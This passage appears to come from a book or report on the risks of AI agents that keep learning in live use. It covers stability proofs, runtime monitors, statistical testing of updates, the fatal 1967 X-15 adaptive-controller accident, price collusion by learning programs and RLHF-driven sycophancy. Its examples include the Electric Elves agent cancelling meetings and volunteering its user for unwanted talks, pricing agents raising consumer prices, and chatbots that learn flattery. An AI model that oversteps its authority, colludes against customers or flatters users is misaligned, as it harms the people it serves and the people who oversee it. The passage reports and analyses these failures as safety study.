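Perkins and Barto tried this on a simulated pendulum that starts by hanging down and has to end up balanced upright. Its motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth. If mass, length and gravity all equal 1, the pendulum's energy is

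E = 1 + cos θ + ½ω²

where θ is its angle from upright and ω its angular velocity. E is 0 when the pendulum hangs still and 2 when it stands upright, so they set L = 2 − E. A motor torque u changes the energy at the rate ωu, which means that pushing in the direction of motion adds energy. The safe menu had two controllers that did this, one pushing twice as hard as the other, with a correction for positions where the motor and gravity would balance. Once E reached 2, the motor switched off and the pendulum swung up by itself.

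They compared this menu with less restricted ones, cutting off any trial after 900 simulated seconds:

| Agent's menu | Share of first 10 tests that reached the goal | Average time in last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two controllers that always add energy | 100% | 21.0 seconds | 35.2 seconds |
| The same two, plus constant pushes left and right | 96% | 19.8 seconds | Cut off |
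| Constant pushes, plus a controller for balancing near the top | 50% | 18.7 seconds | Cut off |

The restricted agent was reliable from the start but ended up about 12% slower than the agent in the last row. It could not learn to turn the pendulum round sooner by pushing against its motion, because such a push briefly removes energy. The middle row shows that safe controllers do not help much when they are optional, because the agent sometimes ignores them.

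A simulated robot arm with three joints gave a similar result. After training, the restricted agent's average cost per test was 320, against 284 for an unrestricted one. But its highest cost in a single test was 2,412, against 244,510 for the unrestricted agent. A maker who cares mainly about the average would choose the unrestricted agent, but the restricted one is probably the better choice if people have to stand near the arm.

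When random disturbances act on the system, the guarantee is weaker: Perkins and Barto can prove that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1, but they cannot put a limit on how long it takes. They also needed to know how the pendulum and the arm behave to find the function L. With that knowledge, as they point out, the agent could learn in simulation, where mistakes harm nobody. The guarantee is therefore easiest to obtain when the agent has the least need to learn live. They suggest finding one function that works for a whole class of systems, so that an agent could safely tune itself to whichever of them it controls.

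More recent work tries to learn L as well. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) trains the Lyapunov function alongside the controller. Earlier methods of this kind needed fresh data from the current controller, but this one can reuse old data, and it improved performance on a simulated pendulum and four-rotor drone. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) explains that control engineers use Lyapunov functions to guarantee stability and barrier functions to guarantee that a system respects its constraints, and that reinforcement learning by itself offers neither guarantee.

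This reduces the need for an expert to supply the function, but the function is now part of the learned state. If it falls along every path in the training data but rises somewhere else, the proof fails. Somebody still has to check the function in states the agent has not visited.

The L and T that an engineer writes for a pendulum describe how to get it upright. Neither stops the pendulum from hitting a person who stands too close.

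#### Limits on what an agent may learn

Looser restrictions do not require a model of the machine. Bryson and Hauser (2002), in *What Monkeys See and Don't Do*, argue that animals have evolved them too. They write that learning is fairly easy to evolve, yet even mammals use it sparingly and within severe limits. In one experiment, a cotton-top tamarin (a small monkey) reaches straight for food inside a clear box that is open on one side, and repeatedly hits the transparent wall. If it practises on an opaque box first, it learns to reach round to the opening and can then manage the clear one. Bryson and Hauser suggest that such limits may let an animal adapt while keeping its behaviour reliable in a dangerous world.

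They proposed building agents this way. Separate modules would learn particular things, such as a map or how to recognise relatives, and a plan would decide when each module acts. A mistake in one module would do less damage to the rest. They also wanted agents to cautiously extend the plan itself. They expected these agents, like the monkeys, to sometimes fail to use a helpful behaviour.

The argument from monkeys is weak because it came in a research proposal without results, and animal learning may be limited for reasons unrelated to safety. A tamarin that keeps hitting a transparent wall may be unable to resist the sight of food, which is close to how Bryson and Hauser planned to model it. The engineering idea doesn't depend on the monkeys, and it would suit Ines's assistant. One module could learn which folder suits each sender, while fixed code decided whether the assistant may hide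 anything. But a module can still learn something false, and a robot with a sound plan will fall downstairs if its map module has learned that the stairs are a corridor.

The logic-based methods that some contributors to AAAI's symposium preferred limit the form of what an agent learns. One such method, inductive logic programming, searches for if-then rules that, together with background facts, account for a set of examples. Nandi Schoots and her co-authors compared it with deep learning on a range of safety properties, according to the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI's *Nandi Schoots’ paper on the safety properties of inductive logic programming* (2021). They found that inductive logic programming could satisfy many of these properties in the domains where people normally use it.

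The method's main weakness is its reliance on symbolic facts, such as "the sender is a supplier". It works well when it has them, but if the input is a photograph, another system, usually a neural network, must extract them first. Readable rules can also be bad. In an experiment for the 2002 symposium, a planning program called Blackbox learned rules to guide its search. It solved far fewer problems when it learned them incrementally, as an agent in live use would have to.

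### Keeping the old version in reserve

Miller and colleagues expected that some updates to the Driver Advocate would be impossible to prove safe. Each agent in the system would have a formal description that included constraints on its behaviour. Learning would add or change rules, producing a new description. The designers would prove the constraints they could, and the system would monitor the rest while the car was in use. During a trial period, the old and new agents would both work on each task, so the system could use the old agent's answer if the new one was late or broke a constraint.

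This protects the driver only from failures that the system can recognise in time. Miller and colleagues conceded that the system could not easily judge advice beforehand, because that meant analysing what the driver did next. They also did not know which constraints affected safety, whether the system could learn this for itself, or what to measure with limited computing power. In their plan, the designers write the first constraints and the agent might one day write more. If a failure violates none of the written constraints, the system raises no alarm and the new agent stays in charge.

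Engineers call this kind of design runtime assurance. A monitor watches a complex controller that nobody has fully verified, and hands control to a simpler, trusted one when necessary. In *When RL and Control meet*, Nowé describes a learning controller with a PID controller as its backup. (PID controllers are a standard industrial type that corrects a machine based on the size, history and trend of its error.) The PID controller supplies the initial behaviour, and later takes over when the learner is uncertain or proposes an action that might be unsafe. Nowé concludes that starting from a safe fallback can also lead to better policies.

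The monitor has to act while the trusted controller can still recover. Suppose a learning controller is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the monitor checks every half-second. The trusted controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop from this speed. But before the next check, the learner might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The car would then cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second, from which it needs 44.1 metres to stop. The monitor must take over if the gap at a check is less than about 54.4 metres, even if the learner was about to brake.

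This guarantee depends on the brakes, the road and the distance sensor, and the learner can change in any way without affecting it. However, the trusted controller will often interrupt when there is no danger. Frequent handovers can also make a machine unstable if they happen at the wrong moments, even when it is stable under either controller alone. Control engineers have dealt with this by using separate thresholds for leaving the trusted controller and returning to it, and by proving that the combined system is stable.

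Keeping the old version in reserve helps less when the agent gives advice. If the new Driver Advocate sounds a needless alarm and the driver looks away from the road, the old version cannot take the alarm back. Ines's assistant is an intermediate case, because a trusted version can unhide a final demand, but this helps only if it happens before the payment is due.

Running two versions side by side also leaves open how to decide when to trust the new one. When they disagree, the driver follows one version's advice, and nobody finds out what would have happened with the other's.

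### Testing each update statistically

Records of the old version's actions can supply some of the missing evidence. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a learner that uses such records to estimate how well a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) would perform. The learner adopts the new policy only if the records show, at a confidence level the user sets, that performance will not fall below a chosen standard.

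The estimate gives each recorded action a weight:

weight = probability that the new version takes this action / probability that the old version took it

Suppose that, for a certain kind of message, the old assistant chose at random and hid 10%, while the new one would hide 30%. Each hidden message then gets a weight of 30/10, or 3, in estimating the new version's failure rate. Out of 10,000 such messages, the old version hid 10 that Ines turned out to need, a failure rate of 0.1%, so the estimate for the new version is 0.3%. But the count of 10 may have been low by luck. At 95% confidence, the old version's expected count is below about 17, so the new version's failure rate is below 17 × 3/10,000, or about 0.5%. If the makers' limit is 1%, they can install the new version. If it is 0.4%, they have to wait for more data, even though the estimate is under the limit.

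This evidence exists only if the old version sometimes did what the new one would do. If it had never hidden a message, its records would contain nothing about the harm that hiding can cause, so the makers would have to let it risk hiding some real mail. Long tasks make the estimate less reliable because the weights multiply. After ten choices with a weight of 3 each, one record counts 59,049 times, so the estimate can depend almost entirely on a single lucky or unlucky run. Language-model agents often make far more than ten choices in a task, so their makers would probably do better to run the new version on test tasks.

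Thomas, da Silva and colleagues extended the idea beyond performance in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They call their algorithms Seldonian, after another of Asimov's characters. The user writes a measure of harm g, which is zero or less when behaviour is acceptable, and picks a tolerance δ. The algorithm must then return a learned state θ for which

P(g(θ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

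For Ines's assistant, g could be the share of messages it wrongly hides, minus 0.001. A typical Seldonian algorithm splits its data in two, chooses a candidate using the first part and tests it on the second. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no solution, and the makers can keep the version they have. In a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, the condition was that a new policy should not make dangerously low blood sugar more common.

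#### What happens when the agent keeps taking the test

An agent that learns every night takes the test every night. Suppose its update rule has gone wrong and proposes 100 unsafe versions, each with a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

On average, five of them pass. Rejected versions disappear and accepted ones go into use, so the testing process collects its own mistakes.

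The remedy is to make the test stricter each time. For the kth test, the makers can allow an error probability of

δₖ = 0.05/(k(k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms cancel when the allowances are added, and the total over K tests is 0.05 × (1 − 1/(K + 1)). This total is always below 0.05, so the chance that any unsafe version ever passes stays below 5%, however long the agent keeps learning. For the 100 unsafe versions, that chance is at most 4.95%.

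Stricter tests need more trials. To show with no failures that the assistant wrongly hides fewer than 1 message in 1,000, the makers would need these numbers:

| Test | Allowed error | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 3,700 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 7,700 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 12,200 |
| 365th | 0.00004% | 14,800 |

The last test is only four times as long as the first, although its allowance is tens of thousands of times smaller. A year of nightly tests takes about 4.7 million trials for each user. Repeating the same 3,000-message test every night would take 1.1 million, but bad versions would get through. If the assistant saves up its lessons and updates once a week, the 4.7 million falls to about 470,000. A maker that tests one version for everybody has a much easier task, because one set of trials covers all users. With a release every five hours, as Cursor has managed, the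 last test of the first year would need about 18,000 clean trials.

The makers could avoid some of this work by combining methods. After an update that only removes an option, they don't have to retest a rule like "never delete", because Gordon's theorem covers that case. They still need to retest the failure rate, because an assistant that can no longer file a doubtful message under Newsletters may start hiding it.

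The calculation assumes that each candidate is tested on messages that had no influence on it. If the assistant learns from the messages it failed on and then retakes the same test, its score will improve whether or not it handles the rest of Ines's mail any better. The test messages must also resemble next month's, which no amount of data from last month can guarantee. Even when both conditions hold, the makers have limited the rate of accidents, not the total number. If Ines receives 100 messages a day, an assistant just within the limit of 1 in 1,000 could still wrongly hide about 36 a year.

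The makers also have to decide what counts as a failure, and someone or something has to notice it. Suppose they count a message as wrongly hidden only if Ines later searches for it. Hiding a final demand for payment then counts as a success if she never hears about it, and an assistant will pass every test if she never suspects that the messages it hides exist.

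## Failures of ordinary learning in live use

An adaptive agent can cause harm without an attacker or a careless user, even when its feedback is accurate and its update rule works as designed. It may adjust itself so strongly that it becomes unstable, or draw a general rule from a few cases. Several agents may also produce a bad result together, even when what each one learned is sensible.

### How a self-adjusting controller becomes unstable

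An autopilot compares an aircraft's motion with the motion the pilot has asked for, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. Its gain is how strongly it reacts to a given error. In a much simplified autopilot that makes one correction at a time, each correction changes the error from e to

(1 − gb)e

where g is the gain and b is how much effect the control surfaces have. If gb is 0.5, each correction halves the error. At 1.5, the aircraft overshoots but ends up only half as far off on the other side, so the error still dies away. At 2.5, each overshoot is one and a half times as large as the error before it, and the aircraft swings further every time, even though every correction pushes in the right direction.

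Control surfaces have little effect in thin air. If b is 0.05 at high altitude, a gain of 10 makes gb equal to 0.5. At low altitude, where b might be 0.25, the same gain makes gb equal to 2.5. A fixed gain of 2 would be safe at low altitude, but in thin air it would remove only a tenth of the error at each step. High-performance aircraft fly in both conditions in a single flight, and *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field of adaptive control to this problem. One early method, the MIT rule of 1958, changed a parameter in whichever direction reduced the error. Engineers soon found that it could make a system unstable if the adjustments lagged too far behind the measurements.

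NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15 rocket planes from 1959 to 1968. One of them, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation small. It therefore did not need measurements of the air or accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The MH-96 flew 65 times, and NASA considered it superior to the fixed-gain systems in the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere.

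The MH-96 estimated its own stability from the strength of the signal in one frequency band, and this estimate could be wrong in either direction. Electrical noise could look like oscillation. On one flight, noise lowered the gain so far that the pilot stopped using the automatic controls and fired the small steering rockets by hand. A large, slow command could saturate the electronics and mask real oscillation, so the MH-96 kept raising the gain after the system had become unstable. The oscillation then grew until the control surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators allowed. From there it sustained itself, which engineers call a limit cycle.

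The X-15 also used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll. On two flights, pitch commands briefly used all of the actuators' capacity, leaving the pilot with no control over roll.

### The crash of 15 November 1967

The X-15-3 broke up on its 65th flight with the MH-96 and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the first and only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give these times:

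| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 drops from its carrier aircraft and climbs |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in the motor of an experiment disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 10:31:40 | Adams starts a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, banks too far, and the nose begins to drift to the right |
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes direct control of the steering rockets |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
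| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The emergency began with the electrical fault. The motor was a commercial part that had flown at lower altitudes without trouble. NASA (2015) explains that nobody had analysed how it would behave at higher altitudes, where its high voltage caused arcing. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance. But the disturbance ended 44 seconds before the MH-96 began to oscillate.

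Adams's own part is harder to establish. The original investigators speculated that he was prone to spatial disorientation, losing track of which way the aircraft was moving. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that this affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They point to an extremely high workload and an attitude indicator with two modes, which he seems to have mistaken for each other. Ground control also told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear.

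The MH-96's limit-cycle oscillation began only after the spin, so it cannot have caused the spin. But Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the loads from the oscillation. Adams seems to have forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control, and disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate at high gain and, according to NASA, considered this benign within the flight control system.

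In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky examined whether a modern adaptive controller would have coped. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and modelled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the surfaces that control pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, entered a spin near its peak altitude and developed a limit cycle, but unlike the real aircraft, it never recovered from the spin.

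They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that has a stability proof, and the aircraft completed the same flight with the same fault. This controller measures more of the aircraft's motion and limits how far its parameters can change. It also calculates how much of the error comes from actuators at their limits, and learns only from the rest. This removes one way that large commands made the MH-96 adapt wrongly.

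Dydek and colleagues' simulation cannot support their conclusion that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. The 80% loss is their assumption about what the arcing did, and they designed the new controller to handle exactly that type of failure. Their simulated pilot was a simple control program that could not misread an instrument, whereas *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) found that electrical, control and instrument failures had substantially affected the real pilot's decisions. Dydek and colleagues gave a fairer description of their study in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), where they called it an examination of "how and what if" scenarios.

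### Errors that no adjustment can remove

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several other adaptive controllers were stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew how complex the controlled machine was. Real machines have small vibrations and delays that a model leaves out, which engineers call unmodelled dynamics. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that unmodelled dynamics could make the controllers unstable.

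The controllers they studied change each parameter k at a rate that depends on the error multiplied by another signal, such as the machine's measured output. Suppose an outside disturbance puts the same wave into both, so that the error is a·sin(ωt) and the signal is c·sin(ωt). Their product is

ac·sin²(ωt)

which is never negative and averages ac/2. After a time t, the parameter has therefore moved by about act/2. If no value of k can remove the error, k keeps moving in the same direction until the controller becomes unstable.

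Rohrs and colleagues simulated a machine that the controller treated as simple and smooth, but which also had a fast, heavily damped vibration. Frequencies are in radians per second:

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant plus a wave at 16.1 | None | Unstable |
| Constant plus a wave at 8 | None | No instability seen |
| Constant | Wave at 16.1 | Unstable |
| Constant | Wave at 8 | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
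| Zero | Constant | Output settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

At 16.1, the machine's response lags by half a cycle, so the controller's corrections reinforce the wave they should cancel. A designer can keep such waves out of the commands but cannot choose the disturbances. The last two rows are more worrying for testers, because the output looks steady while the parameter drifts. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. If one disturbance makes the controller fail after an hour, one a tenth as strong takes 100 hours, so the controller would pass a day-long test.

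Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. The journal version (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) appeared with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström and an editor's note that the paper had "spurred much discussion" for years.

According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the discussion led to two kinds of remedy. One is to vary the commands enough for the controller to learn the right parameters. The other is to change the update rule, for example by adding a leak that constantly pulls each parameter back towards zero. If a disturbance pushes a parameter up by p per second and the leak removes a fraction σ of it per second, the parameter stops rising at p/σ, which is 2 when p = 0.01 and σ = 0.005. The leak also pulls on parameters that are already correct, so the controller loses some accuracy.

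The same endless drift still occurs. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) shows it in a nonlinear adaptive controller under a lasting disturbance, and adds a leak to counter it. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) used projection, which keeps parameters within a fixed range. They proved that all signals then stay bounded for any command and for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. The proof covers only systems with a single state variable, which are far simpler than an aircraft.

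NASA was cautious in adding adaptive control to its Space Launch System, a large rocket. The adaptive part adjusts a conventional fixed-gain controller, making it more responsive when errors become too large and less responsive when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013, NASA tested this design on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion on more than 100 trajectories.

### Acting on too few examples

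Office software can fail in a less mathematical way. Researchers at the University of Southern California built a system called Electric Elves, which gave each member of their group a software agent named Friday. Friday could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. It tracked its user's location but often could not predict whether the user would reach a meeting on time. It could ask the user, who would know, but frequent questions would be a nuisance.

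*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how Friday first learned when to consult its user. Friday used C4.5, a program that builds decision trees from examples. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, such as whether the user is in the building, that leads to a recommendation. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts and asked what the user wanted to do. C4.5 used the answers to build a tree that recommended an action. Friday also asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future, and C4.5 used those answers to build another tree, which decided whether to consult the user.

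When the tree said to consult the user, Friday waited for as long as it took. Colleagues gathered for meetings and wasted their time because an absent user had not replied. The researchers therefore added a time-out. If the user did not answer within five minutes, Friday acted by itself. This helped, but when the system went into use around the clock, it failed in ways that its makers called dramatic:

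| What Friday did | Cause |
|---|---|
| Cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director | It generalised too far from its examples |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The time-out forced a decision, and Friday chose wrongly |
| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It followed a learned rule correctly but ignored the nuisance to everyone else |
| Volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give | It generalised from a few examples, and then the time-out expired |

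A rule that fits a few examples may still be wrong most of the time. Suppose Friday has examples of three similar meetings, all of which the user cancelled. If the user wanted to cancel only 37% of such meetings, three cancellations in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. So the examples cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that a "cancel" rule is wrong for 63% of these meetings. A decision tree with a dozen facts to choose from can also pick one that the three meetings share by chance, such as falling on a Thursday.

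The time-out then turned doubtful recommendations into actions. Suppose users answer within five minutes 60% of the time and always answer correctly, and Friday's fallback is wrong 30% of the time. The share of decisions that go wrong is

0.4 × 0.3 = 12%

At five such decisions a day, that is three mistakes in a working week. The true rate may be higher, because Friday starts the clock only when it has learned that it should not decide alone. If it is wrong half the time when it does decide these alone, 20% of them go wrong.

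Scerri and colleagues replaced the trees with planned sequences of actions, which they call transfer-of-control strategies. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting to allow more time for a reply, and decide by itself only if the user still had not answered. Friday compares strategies using a Markov decision process, estimating how good each decision-maker's choice would be, how likely they are to answer at each moment, and how much harm waiting or postponing would do.

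In an invented example, the penalty is 50 points for a wrong cancellation and 4 for a postponement. If Friday asks once and then acts, the average penalty is 0.12 × 50 = 6 points. Suppose instead that Friday postpones the meeting when the user does not answer, and that 75% of these users answer in the extra time. Only 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 3% of decisions then go wrong. The average penalty is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points for postponements plus 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 for mistakes, a total of 3.1. If the penalty for a mistake were only 5 points, acting after the first five minutes would be better, with an average penalty of 0.6 points compared with 1.75 for postponing.

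Planning that weighs the harm of each outcome addresses all four failures. Friday can calculate that cancelling the director's meeting is too risky to do on its own, and that a short delay is less harmful than a wrong cancellation or an unwanted talk. It can also compare one long postponement with almost 50 short ones, which add up to about four hours, and choose the long one. Users could also forbid particular actions.

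The new version ran for several months and made many thousands of decisions about when to act alone. Scerri and colleagues report that these decisions were consistently sensible, although Pynadath and Tambe were also among its users and may have been more forgiving than other office workers. The new version relied less on learning than the original system. The researchers acknowledge that the decision trees might eventually have learned to balance these costs, but only from a very large amount of data. Instead, they gave the agent a general description of what matters in a decision.

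#### Using new rules immediately

The planning program Blackbox solved far fewer problems when it learned incrementally, which shows why the time between learning a rule and using it matters. People generally expect a program to still solve the problems it could solve before it learned. Sandbox learning, in which the program learns separately from its live work, is one way to meet that expectation. But an agent that needs its new knowledge almost immediately cannot wait for sandbox learning, so the experimenters tested incremental learning.

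Blackbox probably did worse because search rules save time by ruling options out. Suppose a planner solves three delivery problems without driving an empty lorry, and learns a rule that excludes empty trips. If the next problem requires sending an empty lorry to collect a parcel, the planner will fail. Because it then has no solution to learn from, it may not detect that the rule caused the failure. Testing the rule on a few dozen old problems before using it might have revealed the mistake.

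### When several agents learn at once

When two or more agents interact, an update that improves one agent's work may not improve the whole system. Researchers who study multi-agent systems call this social pathology. Suppose every assistant in an office learns that messages marked "urgent" get faster replies. This is true at first, but once they all mark everything as urgent, nobody can use the label to decide what to read first, and a real emergency waits with the rest. Testing one assistant in an office where nobody else used one would not have revealed the problem.

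Pricing software is the best-studied example. Here the agents may do well for their owners, while customers pay more.

In 2020, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published simulations of competing sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In their main setting, two sellers each paid 1 to make a product. Ordinary competition would give a price of about 1.47, and a monopoly would charge about 1.92. Each program chose from 15 prices after seeing what both sellers had charged in the previous round. It kept a table of how much profit it expected from each price in each of the 225 possible situations, and updated an entry every time it used one:

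new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets the weight it gives future profit. The programs often tried random prices at first, then gradually did so less. They could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

The economists measured the outcome as the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers obtained:

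Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 under monopoly. Across a wide range of settings, the two programs reached a Δ of about 0.7 to 0.9. When the economists forced one program to cut its price for a round, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Cartels punish price cuts in the same way to deter their members from making them. With three sellers Δ was about 0.64, and with four it was about 0.56.

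Critics doubt that this would happen in a real market. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down, and few companies would accept losses from random prices for that long. The outcome also depends heavily on the update rule. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were close to the competitive level if, after each round, the programs also updated their estimates for the prices they had not charged. Other economists have argued that some programs in such simulations get stuck at high prices because they stop experimenting too soon.

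German petrol stations, which must report price changes to the authorities as they make them, provide evidence from a real market. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied these stations after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time. Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that affect their profits, so they also used adoption across each station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

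In the 2020 version of the study, profit margins rose by about 9% on average at stations with competitors nearby, but did not rise at stations without any. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which is consistent with the programs slowly learning to avoid a price war.

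Better demand prediction alone does not easily explain this pattern, since it should also benefit stations without competitors. But the economists inferred which stations used the software and could not see how it worked. It may have followed fixed rules that respond quickly to rivals, or rival stations may have bought it from the same supplier. The study is therefore better evidence that pricing software can weaken competition than that the stations' software learned on its own to do so, as the programs did in the simulations.

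### Learning that an action is harmful by taking it

A pricing program that learns only from its own sales has to charge a price to find out what it earns. Similarly, an agent that learns only from its own experience has to take a harmful action to find out that it is harmful. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the idea to the control theorist Feldbaum, who wrote in 1960 that a controller facing an uncertain system must probe the system to learn how it behaves, but cautiously enough to keep it stable. Too much probing leads to poor control, while too much caution may keep the controller from learning enough. Machine-learning researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. The MH-96 explored throughout every flight by raising the gain until the controls began to oscillate, which showed it the highest usable gain.

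Suppose that hiding a certain kind of message does harm one time in 100, and that an email assistant can learn this only from its own mistakes. It will hide about 100 such messages, on average, before one does harm. If 100,000 people have assistants that learn separately, each assistant must make a harmful mistake before it can learn from one, which adds up to at least 100,000 harmful mistakes. The maker could pool the assistants' experience and update all of them after the first few mistakes, but it would have to collect information about people's mail, and a wrong conclusion would also reach everyone.

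An assistant that never explores, and so always hides messages it classifies as worthless, never finds out which of them Ines would have read. It could test itself by showing her one in 20 of them, chosen at random. If it would otherwise hide 100 messages a week and she needs two of those, it will show her a message she needs about once every ten weeks. By then it will have hidden about 19 others that she needed. Showing her more of them would teach it faster but would also put more junk in her inbox.

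This experiment carries little risk because showing a message is safer than hiding it. A driver-assistance system that is learning whether a driver can do without a warning has to take the riskier action and leave the warning out. The designers could use a simulator instead, as Perkins and Barto suggested for their controllers, but a simulator contains only the dangers that somebody has put into it. The X-15's arcing motor would have been harmless in any simulation based on the plane's earlier, lower flights. An agent can also learn about a danger without causing harm if someone who knows about it warns the agent, but the agent then depends on what people tell it and on how it interprets them.

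## Learning the wrong lesson from users

An agent that learns from people usually learns from their reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a click, a correction or a decision to keep talking. A thumbs-up records that somebody liked a reply when they read it, but not whether the reply was true or whether acting on it helped them. Some people also press the button to mislead the agent. The agent can therefore learn something harmful even when the reactions are counted accurately.

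### How a small preference grows

Suppose people often show a chatbot business plans that have a serious flaw. The chatbot can flatter them or point out the flaw. In an invented example, users approve of 70% of the flattering replies and 62% of the frank ones. At each update, the maker changes the model to raise average approval, with a penalty for moving away from the current version. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the best new version gives each style the probability

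p(new) = p(old) × e^(η × approval) / Z

Here η sets the size of the update, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Dividing the formula for flattery by the formula for frankness removes Z, so each update multiplies the odds of flattery by

e^(η × (0.70 − 0.62))

With η = 1 this is about 1.08, which few people would notice. But 50 updates multiply the odds by e^4, or about 55:

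| Updates | Share of flattery, starting from 50% | Share of flattery, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.2% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 99.97% | 75% |
| 150 | Over 99.99% | 99.4% |

Over the first 50 updates, average approval (middle column) rises from 66% to just under 70%, which a maker who watches approval alone would see as a modest success. A test for flattery (right-hand column) would find it in about one reply in 20 after 50 updates and in three out of four after 100.

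*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same exponential formula to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots on people's preferences. The paper defines sycophancy as agreement with a user's false belief. It proves that light training makes a model more sycophantic if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than corrections. Heavy training gives more weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing replies with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. The change is small when the model almost always gives the same answer whatever the user believes, because there is little variation for training to select from.

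The reward comes from people's choices between replies. If these raters favour agreement, a reward model (a program that learns to predict their choices) will give higher scores to replies that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and it does not remove sycophancy already present at the start.

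The maker can also change which model the KL penalty measures distance from. In the example, that model is the latest version, so the changes accumulate with each update. If it were always the released model, the odds of flattery would never exceed e^0.08, or about 1.08 to 1, however often the maker repeated the training. But this would limit shifts toward a better style of reply as much as shifts toward a worse one.

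### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

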